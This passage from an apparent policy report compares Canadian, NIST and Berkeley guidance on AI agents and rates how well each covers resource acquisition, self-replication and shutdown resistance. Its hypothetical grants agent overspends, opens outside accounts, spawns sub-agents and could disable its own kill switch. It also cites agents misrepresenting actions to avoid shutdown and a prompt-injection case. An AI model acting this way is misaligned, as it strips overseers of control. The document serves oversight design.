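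### Agents that need no assessment

The Directive applies only if a system meets five conditions. A federal department must use the system and must have developed, bought or significantly modified it after 1 April 2020. The system must be part of the process behind an administrative decision, which is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It must replace or assist human judgment. It must also be in production and affect real clients.

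The grants agent meets all five, even though an officer makes the award. The scope guide counts businesses among a department's clients, and one of its examples of a covered system triages applications by complexity, using machine-defined criteria.

Suppose instead that the department uses an agent to manage its cloud servers and pay the hosting bills. It would have a bigger budget than the grants agent, more credentials and far better opportunities to copy itself. But because it would not support decisions about clients, the department would not have to complete the questionnaire. Other rules on security, privacy and information management would still apply, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat invites departments to consider complying voluntarily. For these three hazards, though, the condition about administrative decisions selects the wrong systems. How much an agent could acquire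 or how far it could spread depends on its access and permissions, which have little to do with whether its work leads to a decision about a person. The government has since addressed agents separately in its 2026 guide on agentic AI.

The exemption for testing has a similar weakness. The Directive doesn't cover research and experiments as long as the results don't feed into decisions about real clients. According to the guide, this avoids burdening researchers. The exemption makes sense for software that scores applicants, because a score that nobody uses can't harm an applicant. But an agent with internet access can affect outsiders during the test itself, as one did in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber-security exercise in July 2026. A department could run a comparable trial without completing any part of the form.

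## Canada's 2026 guide on agentic AI

On 22 May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which offers federal departments and agencies "practical direction" on AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. The guide applies whether or not an agent's work leads to a decision about a person. It therefore covers an agent that manages a department's cloud servers, even though such an agent needs no Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

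The guide is advice. Most of its provisions are plain instructions or say what staff "should" do, and it sets no penalty for ignoring them. It also does not state the authority under which it was issued. The Government of Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* names its issuer, the Chief Information Officer of Canada, cites the section of the Policy on Service and Digital that permits the guide, and specifies which departments it covers. That guide also mostly makes recommendations, so the practical difference is small, but a department that doubted whether the guide on agents applied to it could not find out from the text.

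The guide supplements the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Departments considering an agent should always check whether the Directive applies. It applies to the grants agent, so the department would also have to complete the questionnaire. The government also advises departments to consider agentic AI only when the intended outcomes are clear, the decision boundaries are explicit, a designated person is accountable, and staff can test, monitor and manage the risks throughout the system's life.

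### Four levels of autonomy

The guide illustrates increasing autonomy with the task of scheduling a meeting. At Level 1, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At Level 2, it proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval. At Level 3, it receives a general instruction to set up a meeting, books it using delegated permissions, logs its actions and notifies the user. At Level 4, it monitors the participants' calendars, reschedules within set constraints and refers exceptions to a person.

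These levels are unrelated to the questionnaire's Levels I to IV, and no control depends on them. They mainly describe how much an agent does without approval, which is only part of the risk. A Level 4 agent with access only to calendars could do little harm, while the grants agent could do much more at Level 3 because it has a budget and database credentials. A department that ranked its agents by level alone could easily scrutinise the wrong ones.

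### Bounded autonomy and recoverability

The guide adds two principles for agents to the government's existing six for generative AI (fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant). *Bounded autonomy* means an agent runs within tight, explicit limits on its data, tools, permissions and scope, with a visible label such as "read only" and a short list of what it can and cannot do. *Recoverability* means staff can easily guide, pause or stop the agent and quickly return it to a safe state. The guide also says departments should assume that agents, tools or credentials may eventually be compromised, and design the system to fail safely.

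Several provisions put these principles into practice:

| Advice in the guide | What it could mean for the grants agent |
|---|---|
| Limit and document the agent's data, tools and actions, with read-only access by default where possible | The agent can read the public registers but can write only to the queue |
| Set data limits and rate limits | The agent can see only current applications and can run a fixed number of searches per hour |
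| Name the people accountable for the agent, including for its sub-agents | One official answers for every sub-agent |
| Give each agent a unique identifier | The logs show which sub-agent took which action |
| Log all actions in a system the agent cannot change | The agent's credentials give it no write access to the logs |
| Keep a pause and disable mechanism outside the agent | An officer can halt the agent without sending it a message |
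| Reassess when tools, data sources, permissions or scope change | A new database credential leads to a new look at the risks |
| Remove access at retirement | The department revokes the credentials when the grant programme ends |

The advice on reassessment improves on the Directive, under which a department could easily treat giving an agent another credential as routine maintenance. But reassessment depends on someone noticing the change, so it works better for credentials the department issues than for ones the agent obtains by itself. Removing access when an agent is retired has the same weakness, because staff can't close an outside account they don't know about.

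The guide's limits also need two additions, a cap on the number of sub-agents and an overall spending limit. The guide suggests neither, although a department could set both when it decides which actions to restrict. A rate limit caps how often an agent can act, but if it applies to each agent separately, forty sub-agents can together act forty times as often as one.

Elsewhere in the guide, the government says departments should design agents so that a person confirms any action that would change the state of a system, such as sending, approving, spending or updating records, unless the action has demonstrably low impact and is trivially reversible. A department might decide that renting a slightly bigger machine meets this exception because it can cancel the rental, and the agent could then exceed its limit without anyone's approval. If every action needed confirmation, though, people would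 have to approve hundreds of small ones and would stop reading them. The government recognises this and tells departments to plan how much oversight they need, who will provide it and how to deal with fatigue.

For each use of a tool, the log should contain the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of information the agent entered. Staff should record the exact values only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires them. This protects applicants' privacy, but if the log shows that the agent opened an account without showing which one, staff would struggle to find and close it. The department should therefore treat account creation as a security matter and log the details.

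### The agent that closed tickets

The first of two case studies in the guide is about an agent that sorts service requests and drafts replies. In the department's ticketing system, certain reply and routing actions automatically mark a request as closed unless someone has prevented this. During a surge in demand, the agent starts triggering closures. Some clients receive incomplete service, and employees have to reopen the requests.

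In the version meant as an example to follow, the agent can only draft replies. It has a short list of allowed actions and can't send final replies or change a ticket's status. If it attempts anything like a closure, it pauses automatically and alerts the team. Staff have a one-click stop button and a tested way to reopen tickets. When a surge causes the agent to trigger closures anyway, staff catch the problem immediately and reopen the affected cases.

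This is slightly puzzling, because an agent that can't change a ticket's status shouldn't have been able to close any. Most likely, an allowed action led the ticketing system to close them. If so, a list of allowed actions limits what the agent does but not how other software responds. For example, the grants agent might be allowed to submit jobs to its cloud account. If the account automatically adds machines when jobs pile up, the agent could exceed its computing limit using only allowed actions. A spending cap on the account would be more reliable.

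### Accidents, outsiders and the agent itself

The agent in the first case makes a mistake, and nothing suggests that it resists the pause. In the second case, a monitoring agent exposes sensitive information because it follows instructions that an outsider hid in a document it was scanning. The remedies include read-only access, a default ban on external sharing, and removing links and scripts from whatever the agent reads.

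The rest of the guide has a similar focus. It attributes overreach to unclear boundaries or to untrusted content, which may be wrong or malicious. Its warning about "misaligned task execution" comes closest to the argument from instrumental convergence. This is when a system optimises for the wrong objective, takes shortcuts or automates steps that need judgment. The guide also warns that agents can drift beyond their designed scope. One could stretch these warnings to cover a grants agent that rents machines to clear its queue, but the guide never discusses an agent that seeks more access for itself, copies itself or resists being stopped.

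Many controls, such as a firm spending cap, work equally well whether an agent is confused, hijacked or pursuing its goal too hard. The cause matters more for the kill switch, because a team that expects only accidents has little reason to check whether the agent could disable it. The guide requires that the agent be unable to change its logs, but requires only that the switch be "external" to the agent. A switch that the department operates through the agent's own cloud account would meet that requirement, even though the agent may have the credentials to disable it.

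An external switch that ends processes and revokes credentials is still much better than asking the model to stop, as in *ShutdownMod*, because it doesn't depend on the model's reply. The switch also has to reach sub-agents, and the guide doesn't specifically advise departments to test it while an agent is in the middle of a task. In the ticket case, staff had tested the procedure for reopening tickets in advance, but the text doesn't mention any test of the stop button.

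Canada's cyber-security agency had already helped to publish franker advice on agents. Six agencies from five countries issued it jointly on 1 May 2026, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published the Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the six agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or constrained. They add that an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to prevent reboots. The uptime example is close to the innocent kind of shutdown resistance, since the agent prevents reboots because they would lower its score.

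The agencies also recommend that organisations prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and regularly test whether agents can get past guardrails, monitors and human approval. Organisations should keep a registry of authorised agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't listed. If the grants agent installed itself on a spare server, this comparison could reveal the copy, whereas unique identifiers alone would not help unless somebody looked for agents without one. The agencies don't discuss self-replication by name, but they warn that agents may start sub-agents in ways that operators can't always see.

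Audience may explain the difference. The agencies write for people who run and defend computer systems, while the Treasury Board Secretariat's guide is for public servants in general, who may find warnings about deceptive agents alarming or far-fetched. That is a reasonable concern, but it doesn't explain why the guide leaves out the practical controls, such as the ban on agents changing their own privileges, since anyone can understand them.

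The two documents also differ on which tasks agents should be used for. The agencies recommend using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The guide favours starting with low-risk internal work, but its examples of useful work include agents that review incoming applications, check them against eligibility rules and retrieve files from internal systems. It also lists grants among the high-impact contexts that carry additional risks. A department could cite the guide to support deploying the grants agent, but would struggle to justify this under the agencies' advice.

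### Applying the coverage test

| Hazard | Coverage | Nearest provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | Indirect, and fairly strong | Limits on tools and permissions, confirmation of spending, reassessment |
| Self-replication | Absent | Limits on actions, unique identifiers |
| Self-proliferation through sub-agents | Indirect | Accountability for sub-agents, unique identifiers |
| Shutdown resistance | Indirect, and fairly strong | External pause and disable mechanism, time to pause |

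The guide covers resource acquisition and shutdown resistance clearly better than the questionnaire does. It suggests that managers use "time to pause" as proof that the safeguards work. A department that measured this on a busy agent would find out whether the agent finished its current file before stopping. Self-replication is still rated absent because a list of permitted actions might show that an agent can install software, but wouldn't lead anyone to consider whether the agent could install a copy of itself.

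The guide does badly on the second half of the test. It produces no score, and a department's findings don't make any control compulsory. The four conditions for considering agentic AI could affect the decision to deploy, but the guide has no procedure for checking whether a department has met them.

### Why a guide, and what it costs

Guidance can be updated faster than the Directive, which is a good reason to put this material there. The Government of Canada published its guide on generative AI in September 2023 and a second version less than six months later. It amended the Directive in April 2021, April 2023 and June 2025, and updated the questionnaire alongside the last two amendments. For the latest amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat first had to complete research, recommendations, consultation and internal approvals. The consultation closed more than five months before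 the amendments were published. If the two-year interval continues, the next amendments will be published around the middle of 2027.

The guide also covers more systems than the Directive, including agents that manage cloud servers and public servants' personal agents, which should be paused, reassigned or deactivated when their owner leaves. The Directive doesn't bind every federal body. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explains that the Canada Revenue Agency, for example, falls outside it because of the agency's own legislation. Such bodies can still follow the guide voluntarily.

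Like the Directive, the guide is weak on experiments. It advises departments to consult privacy, security and legal experts early, except for research that doesn't affect clients. Its advice to begin in a controlled environment offers some protection if the environment is actually controlled.

This flexibility comes with weaker enforcement. The guide has no equivalent of the Directive's duties to publish an assessment and apply the resulting controls. If the grants department decided that its agent didn't need an external kill switch, the guide would not require the department to tell anyone. The Directive's expert reviewers or a deputy head might still raise the matter, but only if they thought of it themselves, and they might never see the cloud-management agent.

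The government doesn't appear to have published a plan to combine the guide and the questionnaire. The guide's provisions direct departments to the Directive but don't mention the questionnaire, and none of the questionnaire's thirteen sections is about agents. Responsibility for any such plan may soon change. *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026) quotes an announcement that a new organisation, Digital Transformation Canada, will take over selected functions from the Treasury Board Secretariat. The announcement doesn't specify whether AI policy is among them.

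Departments will probably use more agents. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the federal government intends to spend $1 billion on adopting AI while cutting the public service by 10% by 2029. The guide relies heavily on people to confirm actions, watch logs and press the stop button, which may be harder to sustain with a smaller workforce.

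One way to combine the two approaches is to follow Australia, whose Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published its expectations for agents in June 2026 as an addendum to an existing technical standard for AI. Canada could add a few scored questions for systems that can spend money, hold credentials or start sub-agents, and keep the explanations in the guide, where officials can revise them quickly. That would still leave out agents that play no part in administrative decisions, unless the government also widened the Directive.

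## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurements and technical standards, released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework applies whether or not a system contributes to a decision about a person, so it covers more systems than Canada's Directive. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a set of slides introducing the framework, defines AI systems as "operating with varying levels of autonomy". This definition includes both the grants agent and an agent that only manages a department's cloud servers.

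The central part of the framework is a list of 72 outcomes, called subcategories, that an organisation should achieve if it manages its AI risks well. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts them into four functions:

| Function | What the organisation does | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibilities and builds a culture that takes risk seriously | 19 |
| Map | Establishes what the system is for, where it will run and what could go wrong | 18 |
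| Measure | Tests and monitors the system for the risks it has found | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, treats the most important risks and responds to incidents | 13 |

The Govern function applies throughout the other three. NIST expects most organisations to start with Map once their policies are in place, then move to Measure or Manage, and to repeat the work for as long as the system runs.

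### Outcomes instead of questions

Map 3.5, a typical subcategory, states that processes for human oversight "are defined, assessed, and documented" in line with the organisation's own policies. It describes an outcome, with no answer box or score, and the organisation decides how much oversight is enough. NIST warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets organisations choose which subcategories to use.

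One good reason to write a framework this way is that the same list has to work for a bank, a hospital and a ten-person software company. Another is that fixed questions tend to suit the systems their author had in mind, which is how Canada's questionnaire came to ask whether a system works in a closed environment. An outcome such as a documented scope makes sense even for a kind of agent that hardly existed in 2023. Leaving out tick boxes also keeps people from rushing through them.

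Under the framework, two organisations can do very different amounts of work and both claim the same outcome. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. But an organisation can meet this measure with its own staff and need not publish the results, so outsiders may never scrutinise a weak claim.

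A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory. It also lists questions that an organisation can answer in its records, and a department could assemble a questionnaire from them. But NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety", and users may use as much or as little of it as they like.

### Deactivating a system

Manage 2.4 is the subcategory closest to shutdown resistance. To achieve it, an organisation needs mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes don't fit their intended use. (To supersede a system here means to bypass it.)

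The grants department could claim to meet Manage 2.4 with a stop button, a named officer and a written procedure. None of these shows what the agent does when the officer presses the button. The agent may hold credentials for the account that the button works through, or a sub-agent may restart it. Manage 2.4 covers whether the department has a way to deactivate the system, but not whether the system might interfere with deactivation.

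NIST wants the mechanisms for halting an AI system to be "in place and applied", but a department could apply them for the first time during an emergency. On the most generous reading, "applied" means that the department has already halted its agent during normal operation and seen how it responds.

The wording of Manage 2.4 may also give no reason to deactivate an agent that rents extra machines to clear the queue by Friday, because the agent has produced the outcome the department intended. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on this function, partly addresses this by adding grounds for deactivation, including risks that exceed the organisation's tolerance and an impending risk that nobody can mitigate in time.

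The Playbook entry for Manage 2.4 also suggests that organisations set incident thresholds, arrange backup systems, preserve evidence and review the root cause of each deactivation. For the grants agent, the most useful suggestion is to work out the upstream and downstream consequences of switching off a system or one of its components. A team that did this properly would have to consider what the sub-agents do after the agent that started them is switched off. One suggested question is what adversarial or stress testing the organisation has carried out. Describing a test that halts the agent in mid-task would be a good answer, but a test with badly scanned application forms would also be acceptable.

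Much of the entry is about keeping the service running, and NIST wants deactivation to cause as little disruption as possible. Its reading list for a neighbouring subcategory includes Chaos Monkey, a Netflix tool that switches off servers at random so that engineers can check whether the service survives. Automatic recovery is good practice for a video service, but it could restart an agent that an officer has just stopped. The department would therefore need to test both that the service recovers from failures and that a stopped agent stays off.

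That list also includes a 2022 paper by Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on standards for catastrophic AI risks. NIST evidently knew of the wider concerns about loss of control, but none of the actions it suggests alongside the list deals with a system that evades its operators.

### Retiring a system and failing safely

Govern 1.7 covers planned retirement. An organisation should have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely and in a way that "does not increase risks". A department that followed this would revoke the agent's credentials and close its cloud account at the end of the grant programme. As under the Canadian guide, the department would still miss an outside account that the agent had opened by itself.

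Under Measure 2.6, the organisation regularly evaluates the system for safety risks and shows that it can "fail safely", particularly beyond its knowledge limits. NIST seems to mean cases such as a triage agent faced with a kind of business it has never seen. An agent that exceeds its budget may understand its job well, so a test of unfamiliar cases wouldn't catch it. The safety metrics are more promising because they include response times for failures. The department could use them to record how long the agent and all its sub-agents take to stop.

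Measure 2.6 covers safety risks "as identified in the map function", and the same phrase appears in the subcategories on security, privacy and bias. A team that doesn't record shutdown resistance during Map has no reason to test for it later. Most of the framework's value for these hazards therefore depends on who does the mapping and which risks they think of.

### Two assessors map the grants agent

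Suppose that two officials each take the grants agent through the Map function. One does the minimum and the other is diligent:

| Map outcome | The minimal assessor writes | The diligent assessor adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Purposes, settings and assumptions | The agent sorts applications for officers | We assume it stays within its budget, and finance will check this daily |
| 1.5 Risk tolerance | At most 2% of applications in the wrong queue | No unauthorised spending, and a full stop within one minute |
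| 2.1 Tasks and methods | A generative model that classifies documents | It can also buy searches, run cloud jobs and start sub-agents |
| 3.3 Application scope | Small-business grants only | A list of the systems it may read or change, and a cap of ten sub-agents |
| 3.5 Human oversight | An officer makes every award | Who can stop the agent, by what route, and whether it could block that route |
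| 4.2 Controls on components | The supplier has a security certificate | Every credential, what it permits and who can revoke it |
| 5.1 Likelihood and size of impacts | Errors and bias could harm applicants | Published incidents in which agents misused their access |

Everything the minimal assessor wrote is true, and a reviewer could not use the Core to show that she had failed to complete the function. NIST's examples may even encourage her to end the assessment early. The examples for Map 2.1 are "classifiers, generative models, recommenders", and "generative model" correctly describes the software inside the agent. The sample system requirement is about respecting users' privacy. A requirement that the system stop when ordered would fit equally well, but she would have to think of it herself.

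The two approaches differ most on Map 5.1. NIST recommends basing estimates of impact on public incident reports and past uses of AI in similar contexts, among other evidence. In early 2023, a diligent assessor would have found little about agents. By autumn 2026, the assessor would have found the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, in which agents left unauthorised accounts behind. Map 5.1 has therefore become more demanding without being redrafted, whereas a fixed question about closed environments would have to be rewritten.

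NIST also recommends involving people from outside the team that built the system. A security engineer, for example, might fill a gap in a weak assessment by asking about the stored credentials. Once the mapping is complete, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The diligent assessor could recommend waiting until somebody has tested the shutdown mechanism, while the minimal assessor would pass on a list of errors and biases to measure.

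### Applying the coverage test to the framework

Since the framework has no questionnaire, its outcomes take the place of questions:

| Hazard | Coverage | Nearest outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | Indirect, and weak | Map 3.3, Map 4.2 |
| Self-replication, and self-proliferation more widely | Absent | Govern 1.6, Measure 2.4 |
| Shutdown resistance | Indirect | Manage 2.4, Measure 2.6 |

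Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems. A copy that the agent made on a spare server wouldn't appear in it, and the organisation would find the copy only by comparing the inventory with what was running, as the six cyber-security agencies advise. Under Measure 2.4 the organisation monitors behaviour in production, but only for the system and components it identified during Map. Neither Govern 1.6 nor Measure 2.4 would lead an assessor to consider whether the system could copy itself.

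The framework does better on the second half of the test than one might expect of a voluntary document. Under Manage 1.1, the organisation determines whether deployment should proceed, and under Measure 2.6, the remaining risk must not exceed the organisation's tolerance. A finding that the agent ignores instructions to stop could therefore keep it out of service. But the department sets its own tolerance and can raise it later without telling anyone.

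### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or sector. In July 2024, NIST published one for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content, because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, describes twelve risks. A footnote offers one possible way to group them:

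| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malfunction | Confidently stated false content; dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias and uniformity; third-party components that nobody can trace or has properly vetted |
| Misuse by people | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; false information; cyberattacks; obscene or abusive content; over-reliance on AI systems or emotional attachment to them |
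| Effects on society | Environmental damage; infringement of intellectual property |
| All three groups | Loss of data privacy |

Most of these risks concern what a model produces or what people do with it. An agent that opens a cloud account has produced no harmful content, and nobody has misused it. Information security is the nearest heading, but the two problems NIST describes there are attackers using AI to break into systems and attackers breaking into AI systems. Neither covers an agent that exceeds its authority using credentials the department gave it.

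The Generative AI Profile mentions AI agents only once. Action MS-2.7-001 lists "autonomous agents" among security threats, alongside reverse engineering and model theft, as something to defend the system against. Elsewhere, the profile uses "agents" to mean chemical and biological agents. It uses "replication" in its discussion of intellectual property to mean copying protected works.

Deactivation gets more attention. One action under Govern 1.7 is to put protocols in place "to ensure GAI [generative AI] systems are able to be deactivated when necessary". This improves on Manage 2.4 because it concerns whether deactivation works. A department would struggle to claim honestly that it had *ensured* this without trying it, and a reviewer could ask whether it had. Another action is to prepare a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk.

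The four actions that NIST adds under Manage 2.4 itself are less helpful. They cover telling people about a deactivation, escalating incidents to whoever is in charge of risk, setting timelines for repairs, and reviewing the criteria for switching a system off. These actions help a department decide when to stop the agent and whom to inform, but they don't show that the agent will stop. NIST did foresee that a system could be hard to retire, and its list of factors to consider includes users' "emotional entanglement" with the system.

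Three other actions could bring the hazards to light in the hands of a thoughtful team:

- **Rehearsing incident plans for third-party technology.** A rehearsal that included a halt would show how the grants agent responds to one.
- **Observing how the system interacts with external networks.** This might reveal an account opened outside the department, although NIST's main concern there is being able to trace where content came from.
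- **Evaluating ways around safety measures.** NIST doesn't specify who might get around them, so a team could include the agent itself.

These and the deactivation protocols slightly strengthen the framework's indirect coverage of resource acquisition and shutdown resistance. The framework still does not cover self-replication. The profile does include protecting model weights against theft, which would also make it harder for an agent to copy them, but for a commercial model that is the provider's responsibility.

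The remit of the working group that advised NIST is part of the explanation. The group concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing the origin and history of content). Most of the suggested actions follow those four topics, and a great many concern provenance, so agents might have received little space even without any rule about evidence.

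### The evidence rule

NIST limited the Generative AI Profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing. Speculative risks that might arise in more advanced future systems "are not considered". NIST promised to add further risks in future revisions as evidence for them appeared.

This is a reasonable rule for a standards agency. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much damage it would do, and likelihood is very hard to estimate without evidence. An organisation also couldn't tell whether a control was worth its cost, or design a test of whether it worked. A list of conceivable dangers has no natural end, and companies can ignore a voluntary document if they find it far-fetched. Leaving out the three hazards was at least defensible in July 2024, when most of the experiments on them had yet to take place.

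However, NIST did not apply the rule consistently. The first of the twelve risks is that AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST's description of this risk begins "In the future". NIST cites research in which language models gave attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine could provide, and concedes that existing tools lack some of the capabilities it describes. It still included the risk, and recommended monitoring what the models can do and which relevant data and tools they can access.

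That was probably the right decision, since the potential harm is enormous. But it means an "evidence base" can consist of serious research into a risk, even if that research has so far found the risk to be small. One could reasonably argue for including self-replication in the profile on the same basis.

The evidence gathered since 2024 comfortably meets the rule for shutdown resistance. *ShutdownMod* and earlier tests measured it directly, and the rule applies regardless of why agents resist. There is less evidence for resource acquisition, but it probably qualifies after the July 2026 incident. Unprompted self-replication is still speculative.

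A strict reader of the rule would therefore add shutdown resistance and resource acquisition but not self-replication. A reader who followed the precedent of the weapons risk would include all three and state that unprompted self-replication looks unlikely at present. The second approach seems better, because the entry would take little effort and an agent's ability to copy itself is already measurable.

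Meeting the rule would give NIST grounds to describe a hazard and suggest some actions, but it wouldn't show that the hazard is likely in a grants office. In the profile, NIST treats a risk as more likely to materialise when someone has demonstrated it "in similar contexts", and most of the evidence on agents comes from coding tasks, hacking challenges and simulated servers. The actions for an ordinary deployer should therefore be modest, such as capping spending and rehearsing how to halt the system.

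A rule that requires evidence first also works only if revisions follow the evidence fairly quickly. Over the two years after July 2024, companies went from selling mostly chatbots to selling agents that write code, shop and manage email. A deployer who relied on the 2024 list would have prepared for the earlier products.

### NIST's work on agents in 2026

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with one another and with other software, and research on agent security and identity.

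The announcement mentions none of the three hazards by name. NIST presents security largely as a condition of adoption, arguing that organisations will hold back from using agents they can't rely on. The listening sessions it planned from April were about barriers to adoption in particular sectors.

Two consultations opened alongside the initiative. The first was a request for information on agent security, with responses due by 9 March. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, it covered security threats, technical safeguards and assessment methods, which is broad enough for a respondent to raise any of the hazards, including an agent that interferes with its own stop mechanism. The second was a concept paper on identifying agents and authorising their actions, open for comment until 2 April.

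ExecutiveGov also summarises concerns that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, published the previous November. The council warned that highly capable models can fail unpredictably at basic tasks, and that one failure can set off others in an automated workflow. It also warned that outsiders could manipulate agents through hidden instructions, corrupted data or unauthorised access to tools. These are accidents and attacks, which also dominate Canada's guide. Unauthorised access to tools overlaps with resource acquisition, but the council worried about what malicious people would do with it.

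A Mondaq commentary argues that the initiative turns agent risk into "a regulatory compliance obligation". This seems overstated, since the commentary also expects the resulting guidelines to be voluntary. Its suggestion that such guidelines can become standard practice without legal force is more plausible.

The work on identity continued in October 2026, when NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Harold Booth, who wrote the post, had helped to lead the working group for the Generative AI Profile. The post is the second in a series that also covers authentication, which establishes which agent is making a request, and authorisation, which determines what that agent may do.

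This line of work is most relevant to resource acquisition of the three hazards. A good authorisation system would record what the grants agent may use and block requests that go beyond it, but it could not control an account with an outside company in this way.

Identity management could also help with self-proliferation, because the department's databases could refuse access to a sub-agent with no identity of its own. A copy of the agent that carries the original's credentials is harder to catch, because the databases may treat the two as a single agent unless somebody notices that it is active in two places.

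The department can revoke an agent's identity without the agent's cooperation, which cuts it off from departmental systems even if it ignores an order to shut down. Staff would still not know whether the agent resists such orders, and a process on rented machines could keep running, though without access to anything useful.

NIST also appears to have issued newer guidance on rogue agents. In a December opinion piece titled *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the agency's approach leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The ratings above apply only to the 2023 framework and the 2024 profile, so a deployer should check the newer guidance as well.

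NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. A few extra words would make Manage 2.4 much stronger. For example, it could say that the mechanism it requires must work even if the system interferes with it, and that someone must have tested it on the running system. Departments that want agent-specific guidance in the framework's format can already use a profile for agents written by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley.

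## The Berkeley profile for AI agents

In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), a detailed trade-press account, names the authors as Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman, Krystal Jackson, Evan R. Murphy and Charlotte Yuan. The profile is for developers and deployers of agents, and also for policymakers, evaluators and regulators.

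The profile is voluntary, like the NIST framework it extends, and a university research centre can't require anything of a government department. PPC Land describes many of the profile's measures as mandates, but Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a critical commentary, treats the same measures as recommendations.

The Berkeley profile keeps NIST's four functions and adds risks and actions specific to agents under the existing subcategories. It argues that most frameworks concentrate on the model, which may not be enough for a system that uses tools, communicates with other agents and runs on its own infrastructure. The grants agent is such a system. Its budget, cloud account, credentials and sub-agents are all outside the model, so an assessor could learn a lot about the model without finding out about any of them.

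### The earlier profile for general-purpose AI

Five of the agent profile's six authors had already worked on a Berkeley profile for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can adapt to many tasks. The first version appeared in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is mainly for companies that develop large, advanced models, and it lists agents among the topics for future versions.

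The profile did include some material on agents. Under Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and size of impacts, it named agentic systems as a factor that could lead to severe harm and described them using the four properties from Chan and colleagues. It recommended running agents with hazardous capabilities in a sandbox (a closed environment for software) and limiting their internet access. Its example of losing control of a system was the system's "ability to escape a sandbox and replicate on another computational system". NIST had left self-replication out of its Generative AI Profile six months earlier.

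NIST excluded speculative risks, whereas Barrett and colleagues advised organisations to track important risks even if nobody could measure them yet. They also wanted organisations to consider how large a harm could be as well as how likely it was, especially if the harm would be irreversible. Self-replication easily qualifies for tracking under this approach, even though there is little evidence that agents do it unprompted. The drawback is a longer list of risks, which can leave a small organisation unsure where to spend its money.

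The 2025 profile also connected these risks to the decision to deploy. It suggested, as an example of an unacceptable-risk threshold, that an organisation should refuse to deploy an agent if the agent could cause physical or psychological harm, there was a substantial chance that it would not follow human intentions, and nobody could adequately prevent or detect this. Few deployers could estimate that chance themselves, but the example at least describes a finding that would rule out deployment.

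In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) applied the high-priority steps from the profile's first version to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. For each model, they rated the fulfilment of each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they found too little information. They used only public documents and did the exercise after the companies had developed the models, whereas a developer would follow the steps during development. They claimed only that the test could help illustrate what the steps meant for real systems. For version 1.1, they tested newer models and published the results separately.

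Such ratings can't establish that the guidance prevents harm. They also partly reflect how much a company publishes, so a careful but secretive developer might score lower than its practices deserve. Both rounds assessed foundation models, the general models on which other products are built. A department can therefore learn little from the ratings about how it would manage with an agent it had bought and connected to its own systems.

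### What the additions make an assessor do

The following section compares how both Berkeley profiles treat three NIST subcategories. The details for 2026 come from PPC Land and the Stanford Law School post. Speeki's company blog post *The loss of control problem* places loss of control under Map 1.1.

| Subcategory | NIST | Berkeley, 2025 | Berkeley, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1: purpose and context | Document the system's purposes, settings and possible impacts | Identify foreseeable misuse, such as disinformation, and effects on people and society | Consider loss of control, including self-proliferation |
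| Map 3.5: human oversight | Define, assess and document oversight | Use selected Playbook actions, such as identifying features that need oversight | Set checkpoints that respond to thresholds or out-of-scope requests |
| Govern 1.7: decommissioning | Have procedures for retiring systems safely | Recognise that a developer can't retire systems others build from released weights | Prepare automatic and manual shutdown, with safeguards against circumvention |

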